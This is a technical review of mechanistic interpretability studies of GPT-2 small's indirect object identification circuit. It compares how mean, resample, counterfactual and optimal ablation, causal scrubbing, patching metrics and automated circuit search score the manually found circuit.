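A rule that always picked the IO name would agree with GPT-2 small on 100% of the model's correct answers and 0% of its errors. Under mean ablation, the manual circuit behaves much like that rule. It does the task well but doesn't reproduce most of GPT-2 small's errors.

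Under resampling, the circuit reproduces more of the model's errors, but it also makes many more of its own. It fails on 8.8% of the prompts the model gets right. Because the model rarely errs, that is more than 20 new errors for every one the circuit reproduces.

Zhang and colleagues found that the circuit still agreed with the model less often on the model's errors when they compared these with correct answers on which the model was equally undecided. They did this to check whether the errors were just near-ties, where any approximation of the model would sometimes differ from it.

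They then searched for missing components and chose 63 from 3,574 candidates, each a head at a particular position. The model got 225 of 26,000 new prompts wrong. Adding the 63 components raised the share of these errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random sets of the same size did worse.

Part of the restored computation changes the queries of the S-inhibition heads and name movers. Another part changes keys, which makes a name mover copy less of the right name and a negative name mover push that name down more. Wang and colleagues traced only the name movers' queries, so they would have missed the changes to keys. The list with the 63 additions is different and much longer, and the search chose it specifically to reproduce errors.

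### Stricter tests

*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) proposed a more demanding test. It ablates every path from the input to the output except those that are important under the hypothesis being tested. In effect, it makes a separate copy of each head for every path that the head lies on. A name mover might then receive clean information through an S-inhibition head, but not the same information through a path outside the hypothesis.

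The method can also test claims about what a component does. For example, if a component detects whether a number is even, swapping in its output from another even number should not change the model's answer. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller and colleagues left path-level tests out of their study, noting that they are often impractical.

The original team came to regard causal scrubbing as a more robust check than their own criteria, and Variengien applied it to the IOI circuit. On the paths outside the circuit he used sentences from the same template with a random subject and indirect object. Unlike ABC prompts, these sentences apparently still repeat a name. He ran two versions on 100 prompts, and the discussion under *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification* includes the results:

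| What the test left intact | Logit difference | Share of the full model's | Standard deviation of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit's heads, with all MLPs on every path | 1.85 | 50% | 57 points |
| Only direct connections between heads inside the circuit, with a few freely chosen inputs | 0.83 | 22% | 64 points |

The first version is closer to the original test, which also kept all the MLPs. In the second, the name movers' keys and values had to come from MLP 0 at the two names, but some inputs, such as the S-inhibition heads' queries, could come from anywhere in the model.

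Variengien gave two reasons why 50% is so far below 87%. First, resampling does more damage than mean ablation. Second, causal scrubbing selects paths rather than nodes. In the original test, the name movers could still read the induction heads' correct output at S2 directly, and causal scrubbing blocks that path.

Later results support the first reason. Miller and colleagues got lower scores from resampling, as did Zhang and colleagues. The second reason is harder to assess, because Miller and colleagues found that removing extra connections raised the score. Both findings could be right, since a path test is stricter than an edge test, but removing connections doesn't lower the score by itself.

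Variengien was unsure how to interpret the numbers. He still thought the circuit was one of the best small sets of paths for describing IOI, but he also thought many other paths matter. The results made him less confident in the explanation but did not give him strong reason to doubt the paper's claims.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a good circuit into three statistical tests, and the IOI circuit failed all of them:

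- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is knocked out, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

The equivalence test is strict. A circuit that fell 1% short of the model on every prompt would fail it, even though it would be an excellent approximation. The failure on the independence test is more informative, because it means the rest of the model still carries information relevant to the task. *InterpBench* (2024) also reports that, under resample ablation, some nodes outside the circuit, not only MLP 0, clearly affect the task. Shi and colleagues add that the published circuits they tested are nevertheless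 far from random.

### The worst prompts

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which the circuit does worst. They tested the circuit at the level of edges, measuring the KL divergence between its output and the full model's on a million pairs of prompts. Each pair combined an IOI prompt with an ABC prompt that supplied the resampled values.

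In one version, the ABC prompt had the same place and object as the IOI prompt. The other version allowed any ABC prompt, because Wang and colleagues' explanation doesn't involve places or objects.

| KL divergence | Same place and object | Any ABC prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.42 | 5.12 |
| Mean | 0.59 | 5.15 |
| 99th percentile | 2.49 | 9.25 |
| Maximum | 8.83 | 14.64 |

With matched prompts, the circuit's output is usually fairly close to the model's, but its rare failures are severe. In one failure, the prompt has Stephen and Jacob having fun at a house and Jacob giving away a necklace. GPT-2 small predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob", with a logit more than 6 above that of any other token. In all ten of the worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list for this version, the circuit predicts the subject's name, which is the mistake that the S-inhibition heads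 are supposed to prevent.

The failures with unmatched prompts look different. In eight of the ten worst cases, the circuit's first choice is "them", which is a natural ending for the ABC prompt, where, for instance, Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone. The circuit is completing the ABC prompt instead of the original one. KL divergence counts this error, but logit difference would not, because it compares only the two names.

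These larger numbers may be unreliable, because in the other two cases the circuit's top prediction is the right name, which is hard to reconcile with a KL divergence above 13. The matched results don't have this problem, and their prompt pairing is closer to researchers' usual practice.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst prompts involve romantic objects, and suggest that these activate parts of the model that normally play no role. "Kiss" and "necklace" are two of the eight objects in the data, but they appear in 13 of the 20 printed cases. The original team had speculated along similar lines in the discussion of their post: a dog might receive a bone, but a kiss makes a person's name more likely, and components outside the circuit might supply that information.

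The pattern is suggestive at best, because four of the 13 cases use the same sentence about Erica and Justin, and another six of the 20 involve a basketball.

### Would another test have produced another list?

Miller and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues might have found a different circuit, and therefore a different algorithm, if they had used a different method. The IOI experiments by Miller and colleagues all score the same circuit, so they don't show this. Wang and colleagues might have kept searching if the circuit had scored 150%, but they had selected its heads by path patching, and a different score would not have changed the path patching results.

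The better evidence comes from X-Proportion, the compiled transformer mentioned earlier. At each position it outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the sequence y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The computation uses only the input, the first MLP, one attention head in the second layer and the output.

The disputed edge runs from the input directly to that head, which uses only the positions of the tokens. Suppose the model processes y, x, z, x, w, and we resample the edge by replacing its values with those from z, w, w, y, x. The letters change but their positions don't, so the head works as before and the circuit does not need the edge. The circuit would need the edge under zero ablation, because setting its values to zero erases the position information.

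In X-Proportion, the ablation changes the list of components, and so which part of the program counts as "the circuit". The algorithm stays the same, because the researchers compiled the model from a known program and never altered it. X-Proportion therefore supports the claim about a different circuit but not the one about a different algorithm.

The clearest precedent for IOI is an early mistake by the original team, who averaged over IOI prompts and so hid the effect of the induction and duplicate token heads. A search that relied on that average could have left those heads out.

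A commenter on the post by Miller and colleagues objected that the right ablation depends on the question being asked. In the commenter's view, someone who wants to know what it takes to reproduce the behavior from scratch should use zero ablation, while someone who wants to know what the circuit does in a typical IOI-like context should measure its average performance when the rest of the model carries values from other prompts. One of the paper's authors largely agreed, replying that this was what they had meant by saying that the ablation determines the task.

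The commenter's argument also helps with the choice between mean and resample ablation. Let $f(x, y)$ be the model's output when the circuit has clean values $x$ and everything else has values $y$ from an ABC prompt. The goal is to measure the average output over many such prompts, $\mathbb{E}_y[f(x, y)]$. Mean ablation instead computes $f(x, \mathbb{E}[y])$, the output for the average values, and the two differ because the model is not linear.

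The author replied that resampling also has a drawback, because it biases the model towards one particular wrong output. This is true of any single run, but averaging the logit difference over many runs, each with a different ABC prompt, estimates the first quantity directly. By the commenter's standard, Zhang and colleagues' resample score of 0.644 is therefore a better answer than their mean-ablation score of 0.956.

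## Which heads are found when the corrupted prompt or the metric changes?

Zhang and Nanda tested whether a different method would produce a different list of heads. They repeated the search for individual heads, varying the corrupted prompt and the metric, and recorded which heads stood out each time.

### Six searches

They took 500 IOI sentences and corrupted each one at S2, the second "John", in one of two ways. The first replaces S2 with the IO name, so the Mary sentence becomes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". This is still an ordinary IOI sentence, but the right answer is now John. The second adds Gaussian noise to the embedding of S2, with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings.

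Zhang and Nanda then restored the original output of each of the 144 heads, one at a time, at every position. They counted a head as detected if its average effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean effect of all the heads. Restoring a head with a negative effect makes the answer worse.

| Damage to S2 | Metric | Name movers (of 3) | Duplicate token (of 2) | S-inhibition (of 4) | Negative name movers (of 2) | Induction (of 2) |
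|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap | Probability | 1: 9.9 | 0 | 3: 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 1: 10.7 | 1: 5.5 |
| Name swap | Logit difference | 1: 9.9 | 0 | 3: 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 2: 10.7, 11.10 | 1: 5.5 |
| Name swap | KL divergence | 1: 9.9 | 0 | 3: 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 2: 10.7, 11.10 | 1: 5.5 |
| Noise | Probability | 0 | 1: 3.0 | 2: 7.9, 8.6 | 2: 10.7, 11.10 | 1: 5.5 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 1: 9.9 | 1: 3.0 | 3: 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 2: 10.7, 11.10 | 1: 5.5 |
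| Noise | KL divergence | 0 | 0 | 2: 7.9, 8.6 | 2: 10.7, 11.10 | 1: 5.5 |

(With noise, probability and KL divergence also pick out 0.10, a fuzzy duplicate token head, but as a harmful head.)

The six searches together found nine heads, all of them in the manual circuit, but each search found only six to eight. Heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 10.7 appeared in every search. No search found the remaining 17 of the manual circuit's 26 heads, which include 9.6 and 10.0, two of the three heads that write the answer. Zhang and Nanda concluded that finding the full circuit takes both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

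The design alone explains some of the omissions. GPT-2 small processes text from left to right, and the original and corrupted prompts are identical up to S2. The previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, act at S1+1, before S2, so their output there is the same in both runs and restoring it has no effect on any metric.

### Which names to corrupt

Restoring a head can only reveal information that differs between the two sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda make this point with a list of possible corruptions of an IOI sentence, and the same reasoning applies to the Mary sentence:

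| Names in the sentence | What differs from the original |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | nothing (the original) |
| Mary and John … Mary | which name is the IO, and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | which name is the IO, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | all of the above |

They recommend small changes for exploring, because these show what each component keeps track of, and large changes for confirming a finished circuit.

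Zhang and Nanda also tried keeping S2 and corrupting S1 and the IO name, either with noise or by substituting two random names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to". The results were almost the reverse of the earlier ones. Five of the six combinations of corruption and metric detected all three name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. The exception was random names with probability, which detected only 9.9. Logit difference also detected 10.7 and 11.10 as harmful with both kinds of corruption. No combination detected any other heads, including the S-inhibition heads.

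The roles of the heads explain the reversal. The corrupted prompt "Alice and Bob … John" does not contain "Mary". Restoring an S-inhibition head can steer the name movers towards the right position, but that position now holds "Alice", so they copy the wrong name. Only restoring the name movers themselves can bring back "Mary", because their own output carries that name.

When the corrupted prompt swaps the name at S2 for the other name, both names are still in the sentence, but the model attends to the wrong one. Restoring one S-inhibition head can redirect several name movers at once, while restoring name mover 9.6 corrects only that head's output. The name movers therefore have smaller effects than the S-inhibition heads that control them.

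The cut-off of two standard deviations above the mean depends on the effects of all the heads, so a head with a substantial effect can miss it when other heads have larger effects. Suppose ten heads each restore 10% of the lost performance and the remaining 134 restore nothing. The cut-off is about 6%, and all ten count as detected. Now suppose that five of the remaining heads restore 40% each. The cut-off rises to about 17%, and the original ten no longer count as detected, although their effects have not changed.

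Two studies from 2026 repeat parts of this comparison. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) restored heads one at a time at END and found the largest positive effects for 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, and a strong negative effect for 10.7. It presents this as a recovery of the known circuit and calls 10.7 a backup head, although Wang and colleagues classed it as a negative name mover. But these are only four of the circuit's 26 heads, and patching only at END cannot detect the nine heads that act at S2 or S1+1.

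*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) patched all 144 heads on 50 IOI prompts with swapped names and ranked head 4.11 seventh by effect. Zhang and Nanda never detected this head. The swap in the newer study probably changes the opening clause too, which would allow 4.11, a previous token head, to have an effect.

### Why probability misses negative heads

In the name-swap searches, probability missed 11.10, which both of the other metrics detected. Zhang and Nanda traced this to simple arithmetic. The effect of restoring a head is

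$$P_{\text{patched}}(\text{IO}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{IO})$$

After a name swap, the model gives the original IO name an average probability of only 0.03. A probability cannot fall below zero, so the worst possible effect is −0.03. Across all heads the mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which puts the lower cut-off at

$$0.003 - 2 \times 0.015 = -0.027$$

A harmful head therefore counts as detected only if its effect falls between −0.027 and −0.03, meaning it removes at least nine tenths of the remaining probability of 0.03. Head 10.7 meets this threshold. Head 11.10 misses it with an effect of −0.022, even though it cuts the probability by nearly three quarters, to about 0.008.

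How much room there is depends on the corruption:

| Corruption | Average probability of the IO name | Lowest possible effect | Negative heads that probability detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at S2 | 0.13 | −0.13 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Name swap at S2 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 10.7 |
| ABC prompt | 0.0005 | −0.0005 | none |

The ABC prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the model gives "Mary" a probability close to zero, and no head can lower it noticeably. Logit difference still detects both negative heads because it has no lower limit. If a head lowers Mary's logit by 1 and doesn't change John's, the logit difference falls by 1 however likely "Mary" was. The same change lowers a probability of 0.5 to 0.27, but a probability of 0.0005 only to about 0.0002.

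The problem arises from restoring heads in a corrupted sentence. On the original sentences, the IO name has an average probability of 0.48, which leaves room for it to rise. Disabling head 11.10 there could in principle reveal its harmful effect even with probability as the metric.

### What noise does to the model

When Zhang and Nanda added noise at S2, restoring head 0.10 appeared harmful when measured by probability or KL divergence. Its effect on logit difference was also negative, but smaller, and it missed the cut-off. They found no such negative effect with name swaps. Restoring the head should have helped, because it normally attends from S2 to S1 and helps to signal that a name has occurred twice.

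They found that the head's usual attention pattern mostly disappears under noise. This makes sense for a head in layer 0, which reads the noisy embedding directly. But the lost pattern cannot fully explain why patching the head does harm, because the patch replaces the head's disturbed output with its output from the original sentence. The harm must come from what later components do with that output, presumably because they read it alongside an S2 vector that is still noisy.

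The name movers' attention is separate evidence that noise disturbs the model. On the original sentences, their attention from END to the IO name averages 0.58. After a name swap, they do the same with the two names' roles exchanged. With noise, they split their attention between the IO name (0.26) and S1 (0.21), which they don't do on any normal IOI sentence.

Zhang and Nanda then restored the values of the S-inhibition heads, which should redirect the name movers. After a name swap, this recovered the full logit difference (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery) and returned the name movers' attention almost to normal. After noise, it recovered only 0.49, and their attention stayed abnormal. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise also reaches the name movers by other routes, but they call their evidence tentative.

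They recommend name swaps where possible, because the corrupted prompt is then still the kind of sentence the model normally handles. Another difficulty with noise is that a model can sometimes still find the right answer if the noise is slightly weaker than researchers commonly use, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. Name swaps are easier to interpret, but noise with logit difference detected more heads than any of the other five searches, all with the expected sign. The duplicate token head 3.0 appeared only in searches that used noise.

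### Logit difference or KL divergence?

In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, logit difference always did at least as well as the other metrics. It detected both negative heads under every corruption they tried, and it never scored a helpful head as harmful by more than the cut-off.

Heimersheim and Nanda give a reason to expect this. The logit difference is close to a linear function of the residual stream, so a head that always lowers the repeated name's logit by 1 raises the logit difference by about 1, whatever the other heads do. But adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or forty, depending on the starting probability.

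Unlike logit difference, KL divergence is also affected by heads that raise both names equally, but the two metrics detected the same seven heads after name swaps at S2. With noise, KL divergence no longer detected 3.0, 8.10 and 9.9. Noise probably disrupts much more than the choice between the two names, and KL divergence measures all of that disruption. KL divergence also failed to detect both negative heads when the corruption was at S1 and the IO name. Zhang and Nanda do not explain this result. The lower limit of zero on probabilities does not account for it, because KL divergence depends on their logarithms, which have no lower limit.

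Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using several metrics, since each takes almost no extra computation once the model has run, and treating agreement among them as stronger evidence than any one result. By that standard, the evidence from single heads is strongest for 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 10.7.

### Corrupting a head instead of restoring it

Zhang and Nanda only restored heads in corrupted runs. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, also tested the reverse. Using 1,000 pairs of IOI and ABC prompts, they restored each head in the ABC run and, separately, corrupted it in the IOI run, measuring both effects by logit difference. A positive number means that the head's original output helps, and the ranks run from most helpful (1) to most harmful (144).

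| Head | Role | Effect of restoring it | Rank | Effect of corrupting it | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | 1 | 0.29 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | 2 | −0.47 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.82 | 3 | 0.38 | 10 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 133 | 1.21 | 1 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.20 | 8 | 0.99 | 3 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 19 | 1.08 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.00 | 63 | 0.54 | 5 |
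| 0.1 | Duplicate token | −0.14 | 139 | 0.18 | 14 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.00 | 62 | 0.45 | 7 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.85 | 143 | −0.83 | 143 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | 144 | −1.25 | 144 |

Head 8.6 shows most clearly that a low score doesn't mean a head is unused. Restoring it in an ABC sentence does almost nothing, because there is no "Mary" for the name movers to find. But corrupting it in the original sentence does more damage than corrupting any other head in the model.

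Head 9.6 shows the opposite pattern. It is the second most helpful head when restored, but corrupting it in the original sentence improves the model's answer.

We can also reproduce one of Zhang and Nanda's results from these numbers. If we apply their cut-off to the restoring effects of all 26 heads in the circuit, and assume that the other 118 heads have no effect, the limits are about 0.61 and −0.56. Five heads fall outside these limits: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, 10.7 and 11.10. Zhang and Nanda detected the same five using logit difference as the metric when they corrupted S1 and the IO name.

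The corrupting effects give a very different list. The limits are about 0.53 and −0.45, and the helpful heads that pass are 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and, narrowly, 3.0. None of these is a name mover, and the name mover 9.6 just qualifies as harmful.

Restoring heads and corrupting them still give different lists when the heads are ranked instead of selected by a cut-off. The 26 most helpful heads include 14 from the manual circuit when the experiment restores heads and 19 when it corrupts them. Eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name and pass on its position are missing from the restoring list. All nine are in the corrupting list, but head 9.9 drops to twelfth place there.

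To explain the disagreement, let $Y(x, h)$ be the logit difference when the model reads prompt $x$ and one head has its output from prompt $h$. With $c$ for the original prompt and $k$ for the corrupted one, the two effects are

$$\text{corrupting} = Y(c,c) - Y(c,k) \qquad \text{restoring} = Y(k,c) - Y(k,k)$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the interaction as the corrupting effect minus the restoring effect. It measures how much a head's usefulness depends on the state of the rest of the model. For head 8.6 it is 1.24, slightly more than the corrupting effect itself. For 9.9 it is −2.28, because the head matters much less when the rest of the model is working normally.

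They also proved a limit on its size:

$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the head, and the last factor measures the curvature of the later computation. If the later computation were linear, the two experiments would always agree. They also agree more closely when the prompts are similar. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.92 with name swaps and 0.51 with ABC prompts.

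With name swaps, however, all four induction heads would drop out of the 26 highest-ranked heads in the corrupting experiment, including 5.5, which ranks second with ABC prompts. Zhang and Nanda did detect 5.5 in every name-swap search, but the two studies probably used different swaps. If "Mary" and "John" trade places throughout the sentence, the repeated name still appears first in the second slot. The position signal is then the same in both versions, so the heads that carry it make no difference. Changing only S2 moves the repeated name to the first slot, so the induction heads matter.

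Corrupting the duplicate token head 0.1 in the original sentence shows that it helps, but restoring it in an ABC sentence slightly lowers the logit difference. A helpful head can therefore get the wrong sign even when the corrupted prompt is an ordinary sentence. This makes the similar result for 0.10 weaker evidence against noise than it seemed, but doesn't affect the evidence from the name movers' attention.

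All these effects are averages over prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the restoring effect across prompts is larger than the average effect. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found similarly wide variation when they measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts. A head with an average effect near zero may do nothing, or it may help on some prompts and hurt on others, and a cut-off applied to averages treats both cases the same way.

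## What changes under optimal ablation?

The value that replaces a head's output can itself reduce performance. If a head's output on the Mary sentence is replaced with its output on the Alice sentence, later heads lose whatever information the head carried about Mary and also receive false information about Alice. The drop in performance combines both effects, so it can exaggerate how much the model relied on the head. Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to minimize the false information.

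### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson use "deletion" for the loss of information and "spoofing" for the insertion of false information. Spoofing can happen in two ways. The replacement value may fit a different prompt, so the model treats the sentence as if it were that prompt. Or the value may conflict with what the other components have computed, creating combinations that never occurred in training and can make the output erratic.

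An example adapted from theirs shows how much the KL divergence can differ between removing a head's information and replacing it with misleading information. Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 100%, and its choice between the two names depends entirely on one head. If we removed the head's information, a sensible output would be 50% for each name, and the KL divergence would be ln 2, or 0.69. If we instead inserted the head's output from a sentence whose answer is "John", the model would give "John" a probability of 100%, and the KL divergence would be infinite.

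To isolate deletion, Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done the task without the component. They measure performance by how close the output stays to the full model's, and they change nothing except the component's value. They also require that the replacement carry no information about the prompt. Many replacements meet these conditions, and optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage:

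$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\big[L(M(X,a),\, M(X))\big]$$

Here $X$ is a random IOI prompt, $M(X)$ is the full model's output, $M(X,a)$ is the output with the component's value fixed at $a$, and $L$ is the loss, which for IOI is the KL divergence.

No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower average loss, and the proof is short. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the component always has the value $a$. Suppose another method draws its replacement $A$ at random, without regard to the prompt. Whenever it happens to draw the value $a$, the prompts are still ordinary IOI prompts, so the average loss in those cases is $g(a)$. The method's overall loss is therefore an average of values of $g$, and an average cannot be smaller than the minimum:

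$$\mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \ge g(a^*)$$

This covers zero ablation, mean ablation over all IOI prompts, and resampling from a random IOI prompt. It does not cover counterfactual ablation, because the matched prompt shares its template, place and object with the original. It also does not cover the means that Wang and colleagues used, because they averaged over each template separately. These last two methods keep some information about the prompt, so in principle they could have a lower loss than optimal ablation.

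### Is resampling always harsher than averaging?

The proof does not provide a ranking of the other methods, and no general ranking exists. For example, suppose a component equals +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, and the loss is the squared difference between the ablated output and the full model's.

Suppose the model's output is the component itself, which is $1$ on half of the prompts and $-1$ on the rest. Replacing it with a constant $a$ gives a squared error of $(a-1)^2$ on the first half and $(a+1)^2$ on the second, which averages to $a^2 + 1$. The best constant is 0, which is also the component's mean, so mean and optimal ablation both give an average squared error of 1. Resampling draws the right value half of the time, with no error, and the wrong value half of the time, with a squared error of 4, so its average is 2.

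Now let the output be the component's absolute value, so that the full model's output is always 1. Resampling leaves the loss unchanged, because +1 and −1 both give the right output. Optimal ablation can use either value, so it also leaves the loss unchanged. Mean ablation inserts 0, a value the component never takes, and raises the loss by 1.

| The model's output | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
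| The component itself | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The component's absolute value | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 if the component is zero or above, otherwise −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last row shows a limit of optimal ablation. An output of 0 would give a loss of only 1, but no value of the component produces that output. Every constant makes the model output +1 or −1, which is wrong half the time. Li and Janson acknowledge this problem, which arises when a component normally conveys strong, exact information and has no value that expresses uncertainty between the possibilities.

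In tests by Miller and colleagues, the IOI circuit scored lower with resampling than with averaging. The absolute-value case shows that this need not hold for other models or tasks.

### One component at a time

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs separately on IOI prompts, using six methods. For optimal ablation, they fitted a separate constant for each token position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and one constant for all later positions.

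| Ablation | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample from a random IOI prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

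For the median component, replacing the mean with a better constant removes two thirds of the loss under mean ablation. The better constant carries no more information about the prompt than the mean does, so Li and Janson attribute the whole difference to spoofing. On this view, the older methods mostly measure damage caused by the replacement value.

Counterfactual ablation comes closest to optimal ablation for the median component, but its average loss is more than eight times as high. A few components with very large counterfactual losses presumably account for most of that average. In the slides for their conference talk, Li and Janson conclude that the extra loss must come from spoofing, because counterfactual ablation removes less information than optimal ablation but still produces a higher loss.

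They treat counterfactual ablation as the best of the earlier methods because the two prompts share most of their words and so conflict less, and they therefore use it as the standard in the last column. A correlation of 0.907 means that the two methods rank the components similarly, but it does not show that the ranking is right. The correlation also depends on what the counterfactual prompts change. If they keep the repeated name in the same slot, as one printed example does, a head that conveys only the position of S1 loses nothing under counterfactual ablation but loses that information under optimal ablation. But the slides show Ash, Serena and Brock in place of Jessie, James and Jessie, which suggests that the prompts do remove the repetition.

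Li and Janson report only summary figures for these experiments, not losses for named heads. Individual heads could move up or down the ranking and still be consistent with the correlations, but the correlations don't show which ones move.

### How the circuit search works

The best constants depend on which edges the circuit keeps, so to find whole circuits, Li and Janson needed a search that could adjust the constants as it ran. Two earlier automated methods, ACDC and edge attribution patching, cannot do this in practice because fitting new constants for every candidate circuit would take too long.

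Their alternative, uniform gradient sampling, gives each of the 32,491 edges a probability $\theta$ of belonging to the circuit and adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent to minimise the loss plus a penalty for each edge kept. This requires knowing how much the loss changes when an edge is kept instead of cut, and testing the edges one by one would again be too slow.

The solution is to cut edges partially. Let an edge carry $\alpha$ times its normal value plus $(1-\alpha)$ times its replacement, so that $\alpha = 1$ keeps the edge and $\alpha = 0$ cuts it. If $L(\alpha)$ is the loss, then

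$$L(1) - L(0) = \int_0^1 L'(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

The right-hand side is the average slope of the loss as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, so the search can estimate the effect of cutting an edge by picking $\alpha$ at random and measuring the slope there.

Suppose the loss is $0.3 + 0.2(1-\alpha)^2$. Cutting the edge raises the loss from 0.3 to 0.5, and the average slope of −0.2 matches that change exactly. The slope at $\alpha = 1$ is zero, so measuring it only in the intact model would wrongly suggest that the edge doesn't matter.

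One pass through the model gives the slopes for many partially cut edges at once. These slopes are approximate because each depends on the state of the other edges. To limit the error, the search cuts an edge partially with probability $\theta(1-\theta)$ and otherwise keeps it whole or cuts it completely. An edge with $\theta = 0.5$, whose place in the circuit is still uncertain, is partially cut a quarter of the time, and an edge with $\theta = 0.99$ about 1% of the time. By the end of training, almost all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and the edges with probabilities above the threshold form the circuit.

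The penalty also affects which heads remain in the circuit, because it is up to 50% higher for edges attached to components with few other edges in the circuit. The search therefore tends to keep a small number of well-connected heads, and a head that contributes through a single edge is more likely to drop out than it would be under a uniform penalty.

When the search uses optimal ablation, it fits the constants and the probabilities at the same time. Each component has one constant, which all its cut edges carry at every token position except that of the padding token at the start.

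### What the search found

The smallest circuit for which Li and Janson give full figures has 385 edges, about 1.2% of the total, and a KL divergence of 0.220. They found it with uniform gradient sampling, using counterfactual ablation rather than optimal ablation for both the search and the scoring. It has 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable loss, and 48% less loss than the best ACDC circuit of comparable size. Uniform gradient sampling also beat the other search methods under mean, resample and optimal ablation.

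GPT-2 small gives the IO name an average probability of 0.49 and odds of about 35 to 1 over the subject's name. By a rough calculation, a model that matched GPT-2 small in every other respect but split the two names' combined probability evenly would have a KL divergence from it of about 0.29. A circuit with a loss of 0.220 does better than that, so it must carry some information about which name is right, but the loss is not negligible.

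Li and Janson ran a separate search with each ablation method and compared the best circuits found at 1,000 edges. The loss with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. Each circuit was scored with the ablation used to find it, so the percentages do not measure how the loss of a single circuit changes with the ablation.

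The proof does not guarantee these results, because mean ablation here uses a different average at each token position, while the optimal constants are the same at every position. Optimal ablation had the lower loss despite this restriction.

Resampling probably does so badly because the replacement activation often comes from a prompt with a different template. Li and Janson studied another task, Greater-Than, in which the model completes a year and every prompt has the same template. With circuits of a few hundred edges, the best loss under resampling was 0.056 for Greater-Than and 1.779 for IOI. The gap was much smaller under mean ablation, with losses of 0.033 for Greater-Than and 0.264 for IOI.

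The paper describes all these circuits by their edge counts and losses. Li and Janson have released their code, but they do not list the heads or edges that the search kept, so their results do not show whether any head on the manual list belongs there.

### Why does the manual circuit look better?

Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the manual circuit had 29% less loss. Under the other three ablation methods, the search found circuits with fewer edges than the manual circuit and 84–85% less loss.

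Spoofing could explain the contrast. Scoring a small circuit means ablating tens of thousands of edges, and under mean or resample ablation each replacement value may do harm. A search can reduce the harm by keeping the edges whose replacement values would do the most damage, even if those edges contribute nothing to IOI. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that carry the relevant information, so their manual circuit lacks this protection. The protection matters less with optimal constants, and the manual circuit then comes close to the best.

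Li and Janson take this as evidence that optimal ablation is the better way to score circuits. They reason that careful manual work probably identified the important components, so a good measure should rate the manual circuit highly. This is reasonable, but partly circular if we also want to use the measure to judge the manual circuit. Someone who doubts that circuit could conclude from the same numbers that optimal ablation is too lenient.

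The "best" circuit is also only the best one the search found. If fitting the constants makes the search harder, a better circuit may exist, and the manual circuit would then be more than 41% from the optimum.

### Could the constants do the circuit's work?

Li and Janson fit the constants to make the ablated model behave like the full one. With 64 numbers for each head and 768 for each MLP and for the input, a circuit can have up to about 19,000 adjustable values. These might help the circuit do the task in a way that GPT-2 small never does.

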